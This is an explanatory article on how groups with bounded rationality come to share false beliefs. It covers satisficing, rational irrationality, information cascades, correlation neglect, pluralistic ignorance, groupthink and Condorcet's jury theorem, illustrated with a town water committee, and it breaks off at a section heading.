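# Bounded rationality in group decisions and the problem of irrational majorities

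## What bounded rationality and a good decision mean for a group

Bounded rationality is decision making under limits of information, time and reasoning ability. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. Juries, boards, parliaments and electorates consist of people with these limits, and they also have to combine their members' judgments by some procedure. That procedure can correct the members' errors, preserve them or make them worse. Economists, psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have all worked on this problem, and one of its harder parts is what happens when most members of a group share the same false belief.

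Suppose a town's tap water contains too much lead, and a committee of five must choose between building a filter plant where the town draws water from the river and replacing the old pipes under its streets. The lead comes from the pipes, but three members believe it comes from the river, so they vote for the filter plant and win.

Those three are a mistaken majority because they make up more than half of the group and hold a false belief on the question. The committee decides by simple majority vote. This is its aggregation rule, the procedure that turns members' judgments or votes into one group judgment. In 70 of every 100 homes, the water is now below the legal limit for lead. New pipes would raise that to 96, while a filter at the river would leave it at 70. The town's health department has said that 90 would be good enough. Such a threshold is called an aspiration level.

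### Bounded rationality and satisficing

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) wrote that the classical model of choice assumes people know all their alternatives, know or can compute the consequences of each, are certain how they value those consequences now and later, and can compare them on a single scale of utility. Simon called rationality bounded when it "falls short of omniscience". People do not know all their alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot work out the consequences.

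Simon first ran into the problem in a decision that two agencies had to make together. In 1934 and 1935 he studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The two heads seemed to agree on the aims of the programme, but they kept disagreeing about how to split the money between physical maintenance and play supervision. An economist would have advised them to divide it so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. They couldn't, because nobody could measure those returns. Each man instead judged spending by a lesser goal that he could observe. The public works head wanted a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation head wanted a place where children played under adult guidance.

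In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that instead of optimizing, people set an aspiration level, look at options one after another, and take the first that meets it. He later named this satisficing. His example is someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price and has to answer each offer before the next one arrives.

Suppose the owner gets one offer a day for three days and must accept the third if he or she hasn't sold by then. Each offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, though the owner doesn't know this. The first offer is $14,000, which is below the aspiration level, so the owner refuses it. The second is $16,000, which is high enough, so the owner accepts it and never learns whether the third would have been $18,000.

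An owner who did know the chances could calculate the best acceptance price for each day. Simon shows in an appendix that it equals the expected sale price if the owner waits and chooses optimally from then on, so the calculation runs backward from the last day:

- On day three the average offer is $15,000, so on day two the owner should accept anything above that.
- Day two is therefore worth ½ × $17,000 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,000, which becomes the acceptance price for day one.
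- The whole sale is worth ¼ × $18,000 + ¾ × $16,000 = $16,500.

The owner who holds out for $15,000 on the first two days also averages $16,500. With an aspiration level of $13,000, the average drops to about $15,940 because the owner accepts offers of $14,000 that were worth refusing. Satisficing saves the owner the calculation, but the result still depends on the aspiration level.

In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering the level also makes a long search more likely to end in something acceptable. A persistent searcher may instead keep the level the same and look for new options. Looking for a satisfactory option can take far less effort than looking for the best one. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10²⁴ variations. By looking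 for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried.

Whether satisficing leads to worse decisions than optimizing depends on the setting. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing is typically inferior when the decision maker knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. When nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance or compute the best option, it can outperform more complex methods. Committees that make public policy can seldom list every outcome, so their failure to optimize is weak evidence that they decided badly.

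### Ignorant, mistaken, unreasonable, inconsistent

People use "irrational" to mean much more than failure to optimize. Simon (1985), in *Human Nature in Politics*, listed what they may mean by it: acting on incorrect facts, ignoring relevant ones, drawing the wrong conclusion, overlooking important alternatives, or serving one impulse at the expense of weightier goals. He thought the word misleading for all of these and preferred to call them forms of bounded rationality. Others have used it far more broadly: the economist Gary Becker applied it to any departure from utility maximization, and Marwala (2013), in *Flexibly-bounded Rationality and Marginalization of Irrationality Theories for Decision Making*, held that even a little irrationality makes a whole decision irrational. Neither usage helps much when a group has gone wrong, because different faults need different remedies. Four conditions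 are worth distinguishing.

A member of the water committee who has seen no test results and has no opinion about the source of the lead is ignorant. She has no false belief to give up, and information would probably help her.

A member who believes that the lead comes from the river is mistaken, but he may still have reasoned well. Suppose the laboratory switched the labels on two bottles, so that the river sample appeared to contain the lead. Three members read the results, had no reason to doubt them, and blamed the river. Simon distinguished the rationality of using a reasonable process from the rationality of making a choice that suits the actual situation. The three members form a majority that is rational in the first sense but not the second.

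An unreasonable belief is one that the believer's evidence does not support, and it can be true. Suppose the labels are switched as before, but three members ignore the results and blame the pipes because they dislike the company that laid them. They are right by luck, so they are not a mistaken majority, though nobody should want them to decide the next question the same way. An irrational majority is mistaken and also holds a belief that its evidence or logic does not support. Three members would be an irrational majority if they had correctly labelled results and still blamed the river because they resented a town upstream.

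Inconsistency concerns how a person's beliefs fit together. A member might believe that all the lead comes from the pipes, that a filter at the river cannot remove lead that enters further down, and that the filter will still remove the lead from the tap water. At least one of these beliefs must be false, but logic alone is not enough to tell which. False beliefs don't have to be inconsistent, since someone can be perfectly consistent and wrong about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists coherence and fit with experience as two of seven meanings of rationality.

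### Random and systematic error

One member's mistake matters less to a group than whether its members err in the same direction. Suppose the river contains 5 micrograms of lead per litre and each member measures it with a cheap test kit. The readings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Four of the five are wrong, but the average is exactly 5 because the errors are random and those above the true value cancel those below it. Suppose instead that all five kits come from a faulty batch that reads 6 micrograms too high. The readings are then 8, 10, 11, 12 and 14, and the average is 11. If the committee recruited a hundred more people with kits from that batch, the average would still be near 11. Adding members does not remove systematic error, which pushes many members' readings in the same direction.

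Systematic error need not be anyone's fault, as the switched labels show, but much of it comes from how people reason. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996), which compares individuals and groups, defines bias as a systematic departure from a standard of judgment, as distinct from random error. It distinguishes three ways of misusing information. People may give evidence the wrong weight, as when they revise a probability too little after learning something new. They may use information they should disregard, such as a defendant's looks in a criminal trial. Or they may neglect information they should use, such as how common a condition is in the population. The standard can come from logic, probability theory or a convention such as the legal rules of evidence, so a finding of bias depends on whether that standard is sound.

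A group's membership affects whether its members' biases cancel out. In his Nobel lecture, Simon recalled a study he published with Dearborn in 1958, in which executives read a casebook description of a company's situation. Sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organization. A board made up only of sales executives would share a bias that a mixed board might dilute.

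Competence, the probability that a member judges a given question correctly, does not measure whether members tend to err together. Five people who are each right 60 per cent of the time may err separately, or they may err on the same occasions because they read the same newspaper. The difference is critical for Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if the group's members err independently and are each right more often than not.

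### Consistency, correctness and adequacy

The water committee's decision could be judged by at least three standards. Consistency requires that the judgments the group endorses can all be true together. Correctness requires that a judgment match the facts, a requirement List calls the correspondence challenge in *Collective Wisdom*. When the question is which of two policies is better, the correct answer is the one that is actually better. Adequacy requires only that the outcome meet the aspiration level, here 90 homes in 100. An outcome can be satisficing in this sense even if nobody on the committee searched in the way Simon described.

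A group can satisfy any one of these and fail the other two. The committee is consistent when it blames the river, believes that a filter will remove all the river's lead, and concludes that a filter will solve the problem. But it has picked the worse policy, which leaves the town at 70.

In a second town many homes have lead pipes indoors as well, so that new street pipes would bring only 85 homes in 100 below the limit, though that is still better than a filter. The committee there votes for new street pipes, the correct choice of the two. It also endorses the judgments that all the lead comes from the street pipes, that new ones would add none, and that some lead would remain at the taps afterwards. Those cannot all be true, and 85 falls short of 90. (A group whose judgments were *all* correct could not be inconsistent, since true statements never contradict each other. Correctness comes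 apart from consistency only when one asks about a particular question.)

A group's decision can be adequate without being accurate, optimal or coherent. Suppose the first committee again blames the river for all the lead and believes that a filter would remove it. It also judges, inconsistently, that lead will persist at the taps unless the plant adds phosphate to the water, so it chooses phosphate. Phosphate coats the inside of old pipes and keeps lead from dissolving, which brings 92 homes in 100 below the limit. The town gets what it needed, even though the committee is wrong about the source, contradicts itself and has chosen the worse policy, since new pipes would have reached 96. Had someone pointed out the contradiction, the majority might well have dropped the phosphate as a waste of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar tension between coherence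 and accuracy, where meeting one standard may hinder meeting the other.

A method can also be right often and still be inadequate. The same entry gives the example of credit-card fraud, which affects fewer than 3 per cent of transactions. A method that labels every transaction legitimate is right more than 97 per cent of the time but catches no fraud.

Adequacy also has a weakness, because someone has to set the level. If aspirations fall whenever results disappoint, as Simon thought they tend to, a group can make almost any outcome adequate by lowering the level. The standard is a real test only if the level is fixed before the result is known, as the health department's was. Members may also disagree about the level. Simon proposed a rule for this case in 1955. Each member *i* receives a pay-off *Vᵢ* and has a threshold *kᵢ*, and an outcome is satisfactory only if *Vᵢ* ≥ *kᵢ* for every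 member. If four members of the committee would settle for 90 homes and the fifth insists on 95, new pipes pass and the filter with phosphate does not. The rule gives each member a veto, and Simon pointed out that it does not guarantee that any option will pass.

### What it means for a group to believe something

Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take the claim that a committee believes anything beyond what its members believe. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, allow that a group may hold knowledge "literally or metaphorically". On a summative view, a group's qualities as a thinker derive from those of its members. According to *The epistemic vices of corporations*, most philosophers reject that view, partly because a group's policies and procedures can give it traits that its members do not display.

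The theory of voting can use a less demanding account of group belief than either position. List (2005), in *Group Knowledge and Group Rationality*, treats collective beliefs as beliefs that the group as a whole endorses and that result from applying an aggregation procedure to individual beliefs. *Inferential collective self-knowledge* describes a model by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit in which the voting procedure and the particular votes can constitute the group's belief. So the water committee can judge that the lead comes from the river without having a group mind, as long as its rule gives that result when applied to its members' judgments.

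A majority can therefore be mistaken without the group being mistaken. Under simple majority voting, if three members blame the river for the lead, that becomes the committee's judgment. If the committee had agreed beforehand to leave questions of fact to its one engineer, who blames the pipes, it would judge that the lead comes from the pipes, even though the same three members still blamed the river. If it had required unanimity, it would have reached no judgment about the source.

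## How a group comes to share a false belief

On the water committee, a laboratory mix-up gave three people the same false belief at once. More often, a false belief spreads because people save effort, copy one another or avoid bad news. Economists and psychologists have several explanations, some of which don't require anyone to reason badly. The remedy depends on the cause, because new evidence may correct people who lack it but will do little for people who would rather not look at it.

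### Rational ignorance and rational irrationality

Voters can have good reason to know little about politics. The American economist Anthony Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957), built a model of democracy in which people must spend time and money to get information. Bryan Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, gives the example of a voter who, after an hour studying politicians' voting records, would switch to a candidate whose policies are $100 better for her. She gains the $100 only if her vote decides the election. If the chance of that is one in a million, the hour is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. Economists use the term "rational ignorance" for staying uninformed because information would take more time and money to get than it is worth. Caplan cites figures from 1996 showing that 94 per cent of Americans knew that a president's term lasts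 four years, but only 52 per cent knew that each state has two senators.

When people are merely ignorant, their guesses err in both directions and the errors largely cancel. But Downs also described how ignorance can lead to shared error. People with a stake in a decision pay to inform the undecided, and supply only facts that favour their own side. If one side has much more to spend, voters may hear only true statements and still form a false belief. A careful listener would allow for the missing facts, but finding them also takes time.

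Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (2013) objects that voters can choose ignorance for Downs's reason only if they know how little one vote matters. Someone who wrongly thinks she already knows enough has not made that choice. Her ignorance would affect the election in the same way as chosen ignorance, but she might study more if she learned what she was missing.

Caplan thinks ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. People who know little should be unsure of themselves, yet he observes that passionate supporters of tariffs can rarely explain the economic case for trade. In Caplan (2001), *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, he treats irrationality as a good that people consume more of when it is cheap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

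1. Some beliefs are pleasant to hold whether or not they are true.
2. A false belief costs the believer something only if acting on it makes the believer worse off.
3. One vote almost never changes the result of a large election, so voting on a false belief costs the voter almost nothing.
4. People sense this at some level, and think less critically where their mistakes are cheap.
5. Many people find the same beliefs pleasant, so their errors lean in the same direction.
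6. Politicians who want to win offer the policies that voters ask for.
7. A democracy can therefore adopt a policy that makes nearly everyone worse off.

Caplan illustrates the fourth premise with a doctor who would like to believe that he operates just as well when drunk. He doesn't indulge the belief because it would bring him lawsuits, but he can vote on the basis of mistaken economic beliefs for years without suffering for it.

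Suppose a tariff would cost each voter $1,000, while believing in tariffs gives each voter $10 worth of comfort. If *p* is the probability that one vote decides the election, a voter gains on balance from the belief when $1,000 × *p* is less than $10, or when *p* is below 1 per cent. In a large electorate, everyone can therefore believe in the tariff and vote for it, leaving each voter $990 worse off.

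The result is different on a committee of five, where one member's vote decides the matter only when the other four split evenly. If each of the four is equally likely to vote either way, that happens 37.5 per cent of the time, so the belief costs the member $375 on average and brings $10. But if each is 96 per cent likely to vote for the tariff, the chance of an even split drops to about 0.9 per cent, and the belief costs about $9, less than it brings. The expected cost of holding a false belief therefore falls as more of a member's colleagues come to share it.

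Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey in which the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University put the same questions to 250 economists with doctorates and 1,510 randomly chosen Americans. The two groups differed by more than chance would explain on 34 of 37 questions. Caplan sorted the differences into four biases. He thinks the public underestimates the benefits of markets, underestimates the benefits of dealing with foreigners, mistakes employment for prosperity, and believes the economy is doing worse than it is. For example, 89 per cent of the economists but only 26 per cent of the public attributed that year's jump in oil prices to supply and demand.

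Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, used the same data to test whether economists are the biased ones, since they tend to have high incomes and secure jobs. He estimated what people would think if they had a doctorate in economics but average income, job security and politics. If economists' privileges and politics explained their views, these hypothetical people would agree with the public, but their estimated views were much closer to those of economists. Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, puts the share of the gap between economists and the public that self-interest explains at less than 20 per cent, and allowing for ideology made the gap slightly wider. Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales later compared a sample of American households with a panel that Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else* (2013) describes as 41 senior economists. According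 to the Richmond Fed, the two groups' rates of agreement differed by an average of 35 percentage points across 19 questions.

The surveys leave little doubt that economists and the public disagree. Caplan admits that economists could still be wrong for some reason nobody has identified, but he thinks the burden of proof now lies with their critics. That is reasonable for a question such as what moves oil prices, but less so for whether layoffs are bad for the economy, because people may disagree about what counts as bad.

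A public that holds a false belief may be uninformed rather than irrational. In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), Jeffrey Friedman recalls a conference in honour of Peter Bauer, an economist who had argued that foreign aid does harm. Economists there wondered why Scandinavians still supported aid, and suggested that it made them feel good. Friedman asked whether anyone had translated Bauer into Finnish, Norwegian or Swedish. He argues that most voters have never heard the economists' arguments, and would find them counterintuitive if they did. Wittman (2005), in *Reply to Caplan*, agrees with Caplan that people are more likely to be irrational when the consequences for them are small, but adds "or uninformed" because irrationality and ignorance are often hard to tell apart.

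A lean in one direction does not prove irrationality either. *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (2025) argues that reasonable and informed voters can be incompetent when their information is asymmetric, even if none of it is misleading. Suppose the lead in a water supply is equally likely to come from the river or the pipes. A test kit points to the river 95 per cent of the time when the river is the source, but also 60 per cent of the time when the pipes are. Someone whose kit points to the river should think the river more likely, at about 61 per cent. If the pipes are the source, about 60 per cent of the people with such kits will get that reading and reach the wrong conclusion by correct reasoning.

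Spencer Paulson argues in *The very idea of rational irrationality* (2024) that Caplan's idea is incoherent, because an explanation that makes someone's behaviour rational should still hold up when that person reflects on it. Suppose a man believes in welfare cuts that would hurt him, because the belief lets him see himself as a rugged individualist and his vote won't matter. Once he notices that this is why he believes in them, he has no reason left to think the cuts are a good idea. Caplan can answer that voters never go through this reasoning and stop asking questions when the answers don't affect them. That preserves his account of what causes the belief, but it makes only the decision to stop inquiring rational and leaves the belief itself unsupported.

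Some people who state a false belief may not actually hold it. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. Small payments for correct answers and for answering "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between the parties. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter: Experimental Edition*, Caplan welcomed this as evidence that people think better when they have something to lose by being wrong. Bullock and colleagues concluded instead that the parties' differences over facts may be more illusory than real, because people who were cheering for their side already knew the right answer, or knew that they didn't have one, before they were offered money.

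Friedman's and Caplan's explanations call for different remedies. If voters have never heard the case for trade, someone could explain it to them. If they prefer not to think about it, only giving them more to lose from being wrong would help, such as through a bet or a vote in a body small enough for each vote to matter. Caplan reports that many economics students learn the material for the exam and remain unconvinced, which fits his explanation better, though students may also resist an argument because they find it weak. His explanation leaves open why so many people find the same errors comforting. Lofthouse (2026) traces the four biases to sympathy and a sense of fairness: losing a job seems unfair, so voters support measures that protect inefficient industries. That would explain why voters share the same errors, but it is an interpretation of Caplan's findings and does not test them.

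### Information cascades

People can also come to share a false belief by learning from each other, even when they all want the truth and reason perfectly. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of how this happens. An information cascade begins when people have good reason to follow those who chose before them, whatever their own evidence shows.

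Suppose the members of a large inquiry announce one after another whether they think the lead comes from the pipes or the river. The two sources are equally likely at the start. Each member has run a private test that is right two-thirds of the time. Members hear the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them, and anyone who finds the two sources equally likely tosses a coin. The lead actually comes from the pipes.

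- The first member has only her own test, so she announces its result.
- The second member does the same if his test agrees with her verdict. If it disagrees, he has one test on each side and tosses a coin.
- Suppose both said "river" and the third member's test points to the pipes. The first verdict doubles the odds in favour of the river. The second is weaker evidence, because it may have come from the coin. A second verdict of "river" has a probability of 5/6 if the river is the source and 4/6 if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds by 5/4. The third member's own test halves them. The result is 2 × 5/4 × 1/2 = 5/4, which still favours the river, so she says "river" against her own test.
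- The fourth member knows that the third would have said "river" in any case and learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was and says "river" too, as does everyone after him.

If the first two members disagree, their tests must have pointed in opposite directions. The evidence cancels out and the third member starts afresh.

The first two both say "river" with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. They both say "pipes" with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree and the process begins again. A wrong cascade therefore eventually forms with probability 2/9 ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A single member relying on one test would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so a hundred members speaking in turn are only slightly more accurate.

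Tossing a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced makes a wrong cascade more likely. If members went by their own test instead, the second verdict would always reveal the second test, and the probability of a wrong cascade would fall to 1/5. Under either rule, members who copy do the best they can for themselves, but their verdicts don't reveal their own evidence to those who speak later.

A cascade breaks easily because the people who join it add no evidence. After two verdicts of "river", the odds in favour of the river are 5 to 2, and they stay there however many people join in. If the town then publishes one more test, no better than the others, that points to the pipes, the odds fall to 5 to 4. For the next member whose own test points to the pipes, the odds are 5 to 8, so that member says "pipes". A cascade could not start at all if members wrote down their verdicts before hearing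 anyone else's.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested for cascades in groups of six. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Each person privately saw one ball drawn from it, heard the earlier guesses, and then guessed aloud which urn it was, earning $2 if correct. In the version with these urns, the earlier guesses were lopsided enough to make a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41. Some of the cascades settled on the wrong urn.

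It is less clear whether people join a cascade for the reasons in the model. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran an extended repetition with 227 people and found that fewer than 10 per cent could make the deductions involved. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the original result and then changed what people were paid for. They observed substantial cascades when they paid people for agreeing with the others. Cascades became less common when everyone's pay depended on whether the majority was right, which gave early speakers a reason to reveal what they had seen.

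### Correlation neglect

Someone who understands cascades will not be much swayed by a long run of identical verdicts. In the inquiry, a hundred verdicts of "river" justify the same confidence as two, which is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A listener who mistook ten of those verdicts for ten separate tests would be more than 99.9 per cent sure. This error of treating reports that share a source as if they were independent is called correlation neglect.

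Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann measured correlation neglect in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number from the signals of four computers. Some saw all four signals. Others saw the first computer's signal and three averages, each of the first signal and one of the other three. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows the first signal can work out the others from the averages.

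Suppose the four signals are 20, 4, 4 and 4, so the best estimate is 8. The second group sees 20, 12, 12 and 12. Averaging those figures gives 14, because the first signal is included in all four and so carries five-eighths of the weight. Many participants in the second group made this mistake, although others made little or no error. Most had the mathematical skill to avoid the mistake. When the experimenters drew attention to the signals behind the averages, estimates improved considerably.

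People can also double-count what they hear in conversation. Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions*, modelled a group whose members correctly combine their own belief with their neighbours' in the first round, then keep using the same rule in every later round. Suppose three members can all hear each other. Two have tests that point to the river and one has a test that points to the pipes, and each test is right two-thirds of the time. After one round, all three correctly put the odds at 2 to 1 for the river. In the second round, each hears the other two say 2 to 1, treats this as new evidence, and multiplies the three figures to get 8 to 1. After the third round, the odds are 512 to 1. The members' confidence in the river has risen from 67 per cent to 99.8 per cent since the first round, although they have received no new evidence.

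Unlike a rational cascade, treating repeated reports as independent evidence requires a mistake in reasoning. The mistake is understandable because tracing every report to its source can take more time and memory than people have. The remedy is to make the sources visible. A group member who knows that ten newspapers reprinted one laboratory's result can count it as one result instead of ten.

Correlation neglect can sometimes improve election results, as Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin showed in *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behavior, and Information Aggregation* (2015). Suppose a voter will desert her usual party only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that the other side's policy is better. One report that is right two-thirds of the time would leave her only 67 per cent sure, so she stays. If she hears the same report twice and counts it twice, she becomes 80 per cent sure and switches. She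 is overconfident, but her vote now reflects what she has heard instead of her party loyalty. This can help the better policy win when enough voters would otherwise ignore their information, but not when most of them have heard the same false report.

### Pluralistic ignorance

A group can appear to share a belief that most of its members reject. In pluralistic ignorance, most members privately disagree with a view but think the others hold it. They go along with it in public, and everyone else takes their behaviour as further evidence that the view is popular. The term goes back to the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport in 1931.

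In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked about 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man attended a session with others from his own neighbourhood. In private, 87 per cent said yes, but nearly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room had said yes.

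The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Among those who had heard the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Several months later, the wives of the men who had heard it were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. The men who chose the service gave up a gift card to do so, which makes it harder to dismiss the private answers as politeness.

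The false belief the men shared was about each other. Suppose four of the water committee's five members privately blame the pipes, but each thinks the other four members blame the river, so they all vote for the filter in a show of hands. A secret ballot would give a different result. If the four really believed that the lead came from the river, they would vote for the filter in secret too. Only then would a majority of the committee be mistaken about the question it has to decide.

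None of this requires irrationality. A member who has only seen others conform has some evidence that they believe the public view, and she may have good reasons not to be the first to object. But if she conforms because she fears the others, she should consider that they may be doing the same. Seeing a count of private opinions can correct her mistake, as it did in Riyadh. People who join the group later are harder to correct, because they may assume the public view is sincere and come to believe it.

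### Collective denial and groupthink

Sometimes the members of a group see bad news and ignore it together. In *Groupthink*, the French economist Roland Bénabou (2013) built a model of this in which people feel pleasure or distress now about what they expect to happen later. That gives them a reason to forget or explain away a warning, but they will then act on a false belief. Whether one person's denial spreads depends on how it affects the others.

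In a simplified example, five partners have put money into a project and receive a report that it is failing. A partner who accepts the report stops investing. A partner who ignores it keeps investing, which eventually costs him 6 and each of the others 2. While he ignores it, he expects to gain 10. Feelings about the future count half as much as the outcome itself.

If the other four partners accept the report, the fifth does better to accept it too. He then expects nothing and loses nothing, so his payoff is 0. If he ignored it, he would gain 5 from pleasant anticipation but lose 6, for a net payoff of −1.

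Now suppose the other four ignore the report. Their investments will cost him 8 whatever he does. If he accepts the report, knowing this lowers his payoff by another 4, for a total of −12. If he ignores it, he gains 5 from pleasant anticipation, loses 6 on his own investment and loses 8 through the others, for a total of −9, so denial is now the better choice. All five can therefore end up at −9, although each would get 0 if everyone accepted the report.

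Denial is contagious here because it harms the others and so makes the truth more painful for them to face. Bénabou named this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. Economists call such choices strategic complements, meaning that the more others do something, the more each person gains by doing it too. If each stubborn partner instead gained the others 2, the one who accepted the report could expect 8, and ignoring it would raise his expectations by only 2, so he would have little reason to deceive himself. Bénabou's *Groupthink* calls denial in this case "self-limiting".

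Each partner in the example chooses sensibly, given his feelings and what the others do, but he ignores his evidence when forming his belief. By the definition used for the water committee, five such partners are an irrational majority. Sending them a second report may not help, since they have already ignored the first. Limiting the damage they can do to each other would help more. If each could withdraw his money, the others' losses would no longer fall on him, and the truth would be easier to face. In Bénabou's model, denial also spreads down a hierarchy, because workers usually suffer more from a manager's mistakes than the manager does from theirs. A manager who accepts bad news therefore makes it easier for everyone below to accept it.

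The American psychologist Irving Janis gave a different account of collective error in the 1970s. He studied failures such as the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and blamed them on what he called groupthink. According to Nautilus' *What Makes Group Decisions Go Wrong. And Right*, he defined it as a "deterioration in mental efficiency, reality testing and moral judgements" that results from group pressure. In Janis's account, members of a close-knit group avoid criticizing their leader's or colleagues' ideas. Bénabou's partners could come to share a false belief even if they disliked each other and never met, as long as each one's losses fell on the rest. So if Bénabou is right, inviting dissent will do little for a group whose members' fortunes depend on each other's mistakes.

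Most of the evidence for both accounts comes from disasters. Bénabou's slides for *Groupthink* quote the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, which blamed NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking". Such cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because investigators who know that a project failed can usually find a warning that someone ignored, and nobody holds an inquiry into projects that succeeded despite an ignored warning. In *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller made a similar complaint about groupthink research. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs using records that had been secret when Janis wrote, and found that political calculation explained much of what Janis had attributed to group pressure.

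Experiments have supported only parts of Janis's theory. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave small teams a problem to discuss under leaders who either pushed their own solution or encouraged others to speak. Teams with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. How well the members knew each other made little difference, although Janis had thought cohesion essential.

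A model by Vicky Chuqiao Yang and colleagues (2021), described in Nautilus, suggests that how strongly people conform matters more than whether they conform at all. In the model, some members of a group judge two options for themselves, while the rest follow others. If the followers change their minds only when a large majority disagrees with them, the group settles on the better option, even when most members start out favouring the worse one. If there are many followers and a slight majority can sway them, the result can depend on which option was popular before anyone had looked into it. Even a group with few followers can settle on the worse option if the people who chose it independently are the least willing to reconsider.

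## Majority voting when members are more often wrong than right

A vote turns the beliefs of a group's members into a decision. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how often that decision will be right. His jury theorem is the best-known mathematical argument for majority rule, but when members are more often wrong than right, the same arithmetic is an argument against it.

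### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

Condorcet considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. The standard version of his theorem has three assumptions:

- Every member has the same competence *p*, and *p* is greater than 1/2.
- Members err independently. For someone who already knows which option is correct, learning that one member is right gives no clue to whether another is.
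- Everyone votes for the option that he or she believes to be correct.

Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to decide correctly than a smaller one, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of members *n*, it is the sum of the probabilities of every split in which more than half are right:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

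Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. In a group of five with a competence of 0.6, all five are right with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346. The majority is therefore right about 68 per cent of the time. The same calculation for other cases gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

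| Members | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

In a very large group, the majority is almost certain to be right even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters, each with a 0.51 probability of being right, would reach the correct decision with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

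The two columns of the table add up to 100 per cent because a member who is right 40 per cent of the time is wrong 60 per cent of the time. As a group grows, the share of correct votes settles close to *p*, which is a majority if *p* is above 1/2 and a minority if it is below. When *p* is below 1/2, a small group may still reach the right answer by luck, but this becomes less likely as members are added, so 101 members with a competence of 0.4 do far worse than one.

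Condorcet knew that voters could be wrong more often than right. *The dark side of the vote* (Morton, Piovesan and Tyran, 2019) quotes his remark that only prejudice can explain why a voter does worse than chance. He also doubted that large assemblies would meet his condition that members be right more often than wrong. *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2014) opens with a passage in which he wrote that the members of a very large assembly cannot all be enlightened and will probably combine much ignorance with many prejudices.

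Misleading evidence can have the same effect as prejudice. Careful and impartial people who relied on the water samples with switched labels would also do worse than a coin toss. Ignorance alone would leave them right half the time. To do worse than that, they must be misled without knowing it, because a voter who knew she was usually wrong on some question could vote against her own opinion and usually be right.

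Robert Goodin and David Estlund observed in *The Persuasiveness of Democratic Majorities* (2004) that if 60 per cent of a large electorate choose one option, the voters' average competence must be close to either 0.6 or 0.4. The majority is almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second. Nobody can tell which case applies from the count alone, so a sceptic has to ask how the voters formed their beliefs.

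### Competence above one half

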